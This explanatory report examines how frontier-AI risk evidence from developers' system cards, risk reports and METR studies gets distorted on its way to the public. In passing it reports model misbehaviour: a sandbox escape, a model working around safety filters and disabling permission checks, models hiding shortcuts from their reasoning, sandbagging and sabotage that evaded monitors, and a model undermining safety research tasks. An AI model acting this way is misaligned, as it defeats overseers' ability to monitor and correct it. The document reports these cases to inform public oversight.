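# Who can explain frontier AI risk to the public, and how conflicts of interest distort the account

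## What is frontier-risk evidence, and who passes it on to the public?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Frontier-risk evidence is any information about whether these models could cause severe harm, including test results, records of incidents, and data on how a company uses its own models. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them.

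Developers, the companies that train the models, hold most of this evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, says that these companies have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Several people select from the evidence, simplify it and reword it before any of it reaches the public. This report calls this work translation, and it calls the people and organizations that pass the evidence from developers to the public intermediaries.

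### The kinds of evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September 2026, contains a typical result. Anthropic gave the model biology and chemistry tests, some run by people and some automated, and judged that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The company also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts on whom the development of a new weapon depends. (The model already has a successor, which the company announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

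Scores need interpretation from the start. In another test, Anthropic measured how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in a range the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to be informative and the people being influenced were simulated. That may well be right, but it is a developer's judgement about its own model.

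Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. An automated audit of the same model found that it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model, and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. It was less likely than earlier models to say falsely that it had finished a task. As Bommasani and colleagues noted, models can often detect that someone is testing them, so they may behave better in a test than elsewhere.

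Incident records describe unplanned events. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Other records concern misuse by people. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic listed threats it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system that followed roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such records fill a gap in testing, because some faults may appear only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, makes this point about AI agents.

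Internal usage data record how a developer's own staff use its models. Anthropic monitors this use and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or started helper programs with the permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Usage data also help show how fast the technology is advancing. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that its research was going significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast.

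Expert forecasts count as evidence even though, unlike the other kinds, they come before anyone has measured anything. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. But forecasters looking at the same partial data disagree. On AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, the California group found in 2025 that some experts thought the danger was decades away, while others thought harm on the scale of whole societies could come within months.

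### System cards, risk reports, thresholds and redactions

Developers publish this material mainly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. In a risk report, the developer argues for its own estimate of how much risk its models pose. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims. One is that there is very unlikely to be severe, pervasive misalignment in a model's behaviour that the company does not know about.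 The report also lists ways the company could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Both documents lean on the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts; California, New York and the European Union have since built laws on them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns the automation of AI research. The company will treat it as crossed in either of two cases:

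- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five;
- it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

The word "expects" allows a forecast to count as well as a measurement. Other thresholds are looser. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the policies of 12 companies and found that many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two since the previous report, one on automated research and one on new biological and chemical weapons. A headline about whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore means little without the wording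 in force that day.

Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting, or removing, information before it publishes a report: legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to mark each redaction and, where it can, briefly justify it. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and to an internal team, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. Under the current policy, a report counts as "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The company's own executives, board or oversight trust decide whether a report qualifies.

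### From raw result to citizen

| Stage | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Raw result | The developer's researchers, sometimes with an evaluator, run a test or log an incident |
| Internal report | The developer's specialists write it and its executives approve it |
| Public document | The developer decides what to leave out and publishes the rest |
| Outside review | An evaluator reads a fuller version and comments in public |
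| News story | A journalist chooses what to lead on |
| Citizen | A voter, worker or user reads the story, or asks a chatbot about it |

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then give final approval. After that, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final text.

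Outside review can come late and can change the document under review. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its assessment of one section of Anthropic's February report. The updated version anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. How much an evaluator sees and what it may publish depend on the terms it agrees with the developer.

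The evidence narrows most at the news stage. Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, ran to 186 pages. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) opened with an unreleased model more capable than the company's best public one. Benzinga led with early signs of faster research. Axios, like most outlets, led with the company's decision to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives this account and says the other outlets all missed the most serious item, the one in its own headline. Each story had a basis in the report, but someone who read only one would have come away with a quite different idea of what Anthropic had disclosed.

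Evidence sometimes passes from the public to the developer instead. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and that in those cases the developer may be among the last to hear. With results from inside a company, however, the public has little choice but to wait until others have heard.

### Conflicts of interest

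Everyone along this line has a job to do and something else to gain. The usual vocabulary for this comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, part of a 2009 study by a US Institute of Medicine committee, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate within limits. Rules tend to focus on money because it is easier to count, but the committee did not consider it necessarily more corrupting than the others.

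Under this definition, a conflict of interest can exist without bad faith and whether or not anyone gives way to it. The committee cited research suggesting that even small gifts can influence a decision without the person noticing. It also answered two common objections. The first, often made by professionals, is that they would never let money affect them, but outsiders have no reliable way to judge their motives. The second is that people should judge the decision itself and ignore the circumstances, but most people affected by a decision cannot do that, and the few who can may manage it only after the damage is done. A citizen with a redacted risk report has much the same difficulty judging the decision.

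By this standard, the conflict of interest inside a developer is clear. The two Anthropic executives who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate also decide whether to deploy the model, and one of them runs the company that sells it. The conflict exists even if both are scrupulous. Intermediaries have secondary interests too. An evaluator may want access to the next model, and a news outlet wants readers. These interests don't always favour reassurance, since an alarming story can also attract readers.

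The committee distinguished a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two duties conflict and either could reasonably come first. Redaction can involve either kind of conflict. A developer that withholds details of a weapons test is weighing the public's safety against the public's knowledge, and both are primary interests. A developer that withholds a training method to keep a lead over competitors is serving a commercial interest. The two kinds of redaction look the same in a published document, so it is useful to have the developer's stated reasons and an outsider's opinion of them.

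### What a good translation does

Allison-Hope and Wallace, who spent decades on corporate reporting about climate and human rights, argue that disclosure should start from its audience. The information should be accurate, clear to the people it is for, and useful for a decision they have to make. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations the article discusses, and Allison-Hope has it as a client; the article declares both facts.) They write mostly with investors in mind, but the same standard suits citizens and gives three tests of a good translation:

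- It is accurate.
- The reader understands it.
- It helps with a decision the reader faces as a voter, a worker or a user.

A statement can pass one or two of these tests and still be of little use. From 1966, American cigarette packs carried a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The warning was true and easy to understand, but tobacco companies had lobbied for it in place of a stronger one. Bommasani and colleagues judge that it kept the companies' broader evidence from smokers.

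Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" has a similar problem. It accurately reports the company's opinion in simple words, but a voter cannot tell from them how large the risk is or what anyone should do about it. The finding about permission checks is more useful to someone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to their files, because they learn that the model has, very rarely, gone beyond what its user allowed. The 0.01% figure is harder to use, because without the total number of responses a reader cannot work out whether this happened five times or five thousand.

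### Why the public's understanding matters

Companies and governments are now deciding, on thin evidence, how fast to proceed. Bommasani and colleagues discuss what the international panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Developers currently make much of the choice between these two risks. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and the people who would bear those dangers have no part in the decision.

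People also cannot avoid this risk by private choice, the way they can reduce other risks by giving up smoking or fastening a seat belt. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody can meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once it is in wide use. People therefore have to rely on collective means, chiefly votes and laws. Anthropic itself argues that no single company can keep the overall risk low, because if one paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It would prefer third parties, possibly national regulators, to judge every developer's case for safety. The argument is reasonable, but also convenient for Anthropic, which used it to explain why it had dropped an earlier commitment to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. To weigh the argument, voters need some understanding of the underlying evidence.

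The public can rely on experts without understanding the evidence when a field has settled standards and a long record of trial and error. People who climb stairs, for example, don't need to know the building code. But Bommasani and colleagues described the testing of AI models in 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc", and experts differed by decades on when the worst harms might arrive. Even with better tests, how much danger to accept in return for faster medicine or cheaper software would remain partly a question of values, on which a specialist's opinion should count no more than anyone else's. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, opinion on generative AI was divided, with 48% worried or pessimistic and 38% optimistic or excited.

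## What gets lost when a technical finding is put in plain words?

A finding can change its meaning on the way to the public even when everyone who reports it is honest, because any summary leaves out most of the detail, usually including the conditions under which the finding holds. This happened to two of the best-known results from METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's February report. One seemed to show that AI tools were less useful than people thought, the other that AI was improving very fast, and readers drew broader conclusions from both than the results supported.

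### A chart title about slower programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve). The programmers had worked on these projects for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers in effect tossed a coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the strongest models.

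The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but after the trial the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues warned that AI tools might still be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up the same people on the same work.

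METR has described choosing the title of its main chart carefully because it expected many people to see only that chart. Reusing the paper's title would have been safe, but that title names the subject without giving the result, and the team thought readers would supply their own. One candidate used the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for this gap between belief and fact was stronger than the evidence for the 19% slowdown, whose confidence interval came close to zero. The team also expected the gap to appear in more settings than the 19% figure would.

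METR still rejected that title, because the trial had measured a slowdown and a title about overestimates would not have conveyed that adequately. The team also had reason to distrust its own preference. Many METR researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that the world was unprepared, and the slowdown fit poorly with METR's earlier work. If their general view was wrong, playing down the slowdown would have misled people. So they started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as they could fit in the title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

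That was probably the right decision, since outsiders can't correct an evaluator that leads only with the lessons it already believes. But it put the less robust of the two claims in the headline, and that claim is now out of date.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR called the data unreliable. Some programmers would not join a study that made them do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thought the true saving was likely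 larger, but could not say by how much.

Shorter versions soon left out these cautions. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts saying that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts omit the interval, the 47 new recruits and METR's own verdict on the data. They also confuse time saved with productivity, since someone who needs 18% less time gets about 22% more done per hour. METR wrote the result as a speedup of -18%, which led at least one online summary to record those ten programmers as 18% slower. METR itself used firmer wording when it had less room. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said the data suggested that recent models "cause material acceleration", before adding a caveat about the method, although both intervals include no effect.

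METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave each participant eight hours to make the same program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6, so a headline could easily get it wrong by saying that AI makes researchers 1.8 times as fast.

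### How a software measure came to stand for all work

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. It rates an AI model by the length of task the model can handle, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

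success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter and equals h divided by 4^(1/b). If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. The model usually finishes much sooner. The figure also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an office worker does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and the people METR times are new to each one, rather like freelancers on their first day.

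Many readers nevertheless took the measure to cover all tasks. METR had discussed the limits at length in the paper, but later wished it had been clearer about them in places like the blog post. A later version of the paper is titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) still said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, whereas METR had found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling.

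METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar growth but very different levels. A METR researcher who co-led the original paper estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

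The numbers are also much less exact than they look. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the same author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 literally. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

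### The critics, and the current figure

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart can't be fixed. Witkin estimates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task in its main set. METR recruited the participants largely through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which may have encouraged them to work slowly, though it also offered bonuses for speed. About a third of the tasks in the wider collection had public solutions that models could have seen in training. No model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, which look more like real work.

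Witkin's most damaging evidence comes from METR's appendix. METR gave some problems from its own code to its engineers and to the outsiders whose times it uses as the human baseline, and the engineers solved them 5 to 18 times as fast. A "five-hour task" may therefore take an hour for someone who knows the code. METR tells readers to imagine a newcomer doing the task, but that qualification rarely appears beside the number.

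A common reply is that slow humans would shift the whole curve without changing the growth rate. Witkin disagrees, because real experts might shorten the long tasks more than the short ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this dispute in November by including the uncertainty about human times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so some flaws understate the models' horizons. The analysis could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time.

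This evidence justifies more confidence in the trend than in any single point on it, but the trend also needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

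METR's current figures date from 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour, and the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. The older task set could not give reliable values above 16 hours.

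The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. The same story says the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR had reported seven months, possibly speeding up to four in 2024, but the story gives the four-month figure without the "possibly".

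Data from real workplaces give much lower numbers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed three quarters of a group of complex coding tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the underlying data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to check an extrapolation of METR's chart. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of what works out at about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours comes from a conversion based on a general index of AI ability, not from a METR measurement. Naam also responds to objections, including one about impossible tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from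 the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

These results can all be true because they concern different tasks and different levels of reliability. A one-line summary that leaves out those details can make the same models seem able to work unsupervised for long periods or unable to do so for even fifteen minutes.

### What tends to go missing

Scope is lost first, because it is usually stated in an adjective or a subordinate clause. "Software tasks that a computer can mark" becomes "tasks", and then "AI". Uncertainty is lost almost as easily. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* notes that people tend to demand exact information about risks even when no exact information exists, which may be why "12 hours" is repeated more often than the range "5 to 66 hours". Press releases sometimes exaggerate, but a writer can lose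 scope and uncertainty just by cutting words.

People can also read a safety result that found no evidence of danger as evidence that the model is safe. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 300 tests in a row. So 300 passes do not rule out one failure in every hundred uses, even if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better because it has detected the test. The METR author quoted above likewise estimates that measuring reliability at 99% would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

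Readers can easily mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of no effect. A news summary of Anthropic's inconclusive test of influence campaigns could accurately say that the company found no conclusive evidence of danger, and most readers would feel reassured, although the score was in the worrying range. The same mistake can make AI look useless. The interval for METR's new recruits includes zero, but that does not show that AI made no difference to them.

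Readers also tend to treat a threshold as a sharp line between safety and danger, or between success and failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Capability thresholds are sharper in a policy, which needs a point at which somebody has to act, but ability does not jump at that point. "Below the threshold" would have been a correct summary of what Anthropic disclosed in August about the pace of its research, but it would have left out that AI had sped the research up.

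### Experiments on wording

Psychologists and doctors have tested several ways to keep more of the meaning. One set of experiments used reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives words for probability fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from a report and estimate the probabilities its writers had in mind. Some got only the words, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range inside each sentence.

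People read "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their readings also varied with their views on climate change. The table of definitions did little to fix this, but putting numbers in the sentence helped more. A larger 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, found much the same pattern. A change from "very low" to "low" with no number attached is likely to have the same problem, because people who already fear AI and people who trust it can each supply the number they prefer.

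Communicators often leave out uncertainty because they worry that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and global warming, presented as a single figure, a figure with a numerical range, or a figure with a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal. Trust also depends on who is speaking, but fear of losing a lot of it is a poor reason to leave out a range.

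The strongest results came from drug advertising. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials with American adults aged 35 to 70. One group received real advertisements, including the usual page of small print. The other received the same advertisements with the small print replaced by a facts box, a table showing what happened to people who took the drug and people who did not.

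| What readers got right or chose | With the facts box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Saw that one heartburn drug was much more effective than the other | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug for themselves | 68% | 31% |
| Gave the correct size of a statin's benefit | 72% | 9% |

The heartburn trial had 231 participants, and the heart disease drug trial, which included the statin, had 219. Of the people who saw the small print, 65% overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more. Fewer than half of the people invited to each trial completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. But the low response rate is unlikely to explain gaps this wide, and they show that ordinary readers can use numbers when given the right comparison.

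### Risks with no track record

Only some evidence about frontier AI risk suits a drug facts box, which depends on trials comparing people who take a drug with people who don't. A test of whether a model helps beginners with a dangerous laboratory task can be reported this way, by giving how many succeeded with the model and how many without it. No such comparison can measure the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI, so putting an estimate of it in a box would make a judgement look like a count.

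The lesson about probability words applies better to AI risk, because many of the IPCC's probabilities also rest partly on expert judgement. A developer that calls a risk "low" could follow the word with the probability range it means. The range might be badly wrong, but other experts could dispute it, and readers could see how much it changed between reports.

The findings on trust are a weaker guide to forecasts of AI harm, because the experiments mostly concerned facts such as the unemployment rate, where statisticians can calculate a margin of error. Experts' forecasts of AI harm differ by decades because they disagree about how the world works. Stating that disagreement and the reasons for it still seems better than averaging the forecasts into one number, but it is unclear whether readers would take it as calmly as they took a margin of error.

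### As accurate as the length allows

METR could avoid some misreadings by publishing no summaries at all, but people with less knowledge of the work would then write their own. Its rule is to give the most accurate description it can at each length, from one sentence to a full paper. Applied to the November time horizon, the rule might produce something like this:

| Length | Statement |
|---|---|
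| Headline | AI succeeds about half the time at some software tasks that take people days |
| One sentence | On software tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, the best public AI models succeed about half the time when the task would take a skilled newcomer up to 27 hours |
| Short paragraph | The sentence above, plus: the 27 hours is an estimate and people who know the code would be faster; AI does worse on messy work and on tasks that call for judgement; the figure says how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone |

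The headline drops the exact number of hours before "software" or "about half the time", because removing either of those would change the claim.

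## What do AI developers publish about risk, and can a citizen use it?

Developers are well placed to explain their own evidence to the public. They hold the results, employ the people who ran the tests, and can publish on the day a model comes out. They can also report things that no outsider could have found. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example that most adults could follow. In one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

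Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosures also give outsiders a record against which to check a company's later claims and practices.

AI developers have an obvious conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own systems. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Even a complete and honest document may be of little use to a citizen if it is too long or too technical, or doesn't address what the citizen wants to know.

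### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, along with *Safety overview* (2026), a short web version of the card's opening.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 200 pages | Roughly 40,000 words |
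| Summary | Four pages | Seven numbered points, under 1,000 words |
| Overall risk | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low rather than very low", with no probability | No overall rating; "Critical" describes the model's hacking ability |
| Something a citizen can use | The model is more willing than Mythos 5 to answer when it may be wrong | The model is less likely than the previous one to make unauthorised payments or destroy data |
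| Something a citizen cannot judge | Whether a "low" risk of catastrophe is acceptable | How common serious misbehaviour is, since the summary says only that it has roughly halved |

Anthropic's summary contains several findings that matter to ordinary users. On factual questions without access to reference material, the model answers more often than Mythos 5 did, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones. It is also "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. If a business instructs it to lie, for example to a customer asking about a refund, it complies more often, provided it rates the harm as low. But both findings appear in a dense paragraph on the third page of the summary, between a sandbox incident and a remark about covert side tasks, and after terms such as "CB-1", "ExploitGym" and "helpful-only variant".

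The summary's rating of catastrophic risk is easier to find, but even Anthropic has published a wrong one. In June, it rated the risk "low" in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although its estimate was still "very low" and rose to "low" only two months later. A lay reader had little chance of noticing the mistake, which Anthropic corrected 16 days after publication.

OpenAI's overview is much easier to read. Its first point is a good one-sentence explanation of the Critical level: with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports in four other points that Astra is safer or more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and announces wider monitoring in another.

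The remaining point is bad news, and OpenAI deserves credit for including it among the seven. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over what it writes there than Sol had and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and sometimes its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

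If a model can hide what it is doing in a test, good test results are somewhat weaker evidence, and this may weaken the claim, two points earlier, that Astra is better aligned. In the full card, OpenAI ends the point about alignment by directing readers to the limitations that arise when a model realises someone is testing it, but the web overview omits that sentence. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations and explained that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. By then, many of the people who would ever read about Astra's safety had presumably done so.

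In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but the overview does not give either number of flags. The full card is sometimes more informative. In one set of tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read, and the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This means that successful attacks fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480, but OpenAI does not provide that conversion. It does warn that it built some of its other tests from unusually difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. A citizen who saw those tables without the warning could easily be too alarmed.

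### What practised readers make of the cards

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June card with four of the company's earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot get. The reviewers found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data, though it had stopped giving some of the detail about leaked questions.

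Their most serious complaint concerned emphasis. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but quietly and "beneath a reassuring headline", in Simula's words. The reviewers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regarded the pattern as common to the industry. (Simula's article does not give the original rate behind the sevenfold increase.)

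Complete disclosure, then, does not guarantee a fair impression. Few people will read far enough to correct a summary that is too optimistic, and even enthusiasts take shortcuts. The June system card ran to 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, discussed it under the heading "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and covered only briefly whatever had not changed much.

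Reading a whole card is also not enough to check the developer's conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card. In one exercise it covered, teams used the new model on hard scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". If someone who regularly reviews these cards cannot tell what result would cross the threshold, a voter cannot check the decision either and can only choose whether to trust the company.

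### When publication was voluntary

Until recently, developers published these documents because they had promised to. The weakness of that arrangement became clear in late March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and called it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out on 9 April that there was still no model card, the name Google used for its system cards. Google had joined three sets of public commitments that bore on the matter:

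- at the White House in July 2023, to publish reports on major new models, including safety tests and significant limitations;
- under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
- at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to be open about its risk assessments and about any part outsiders played in them.

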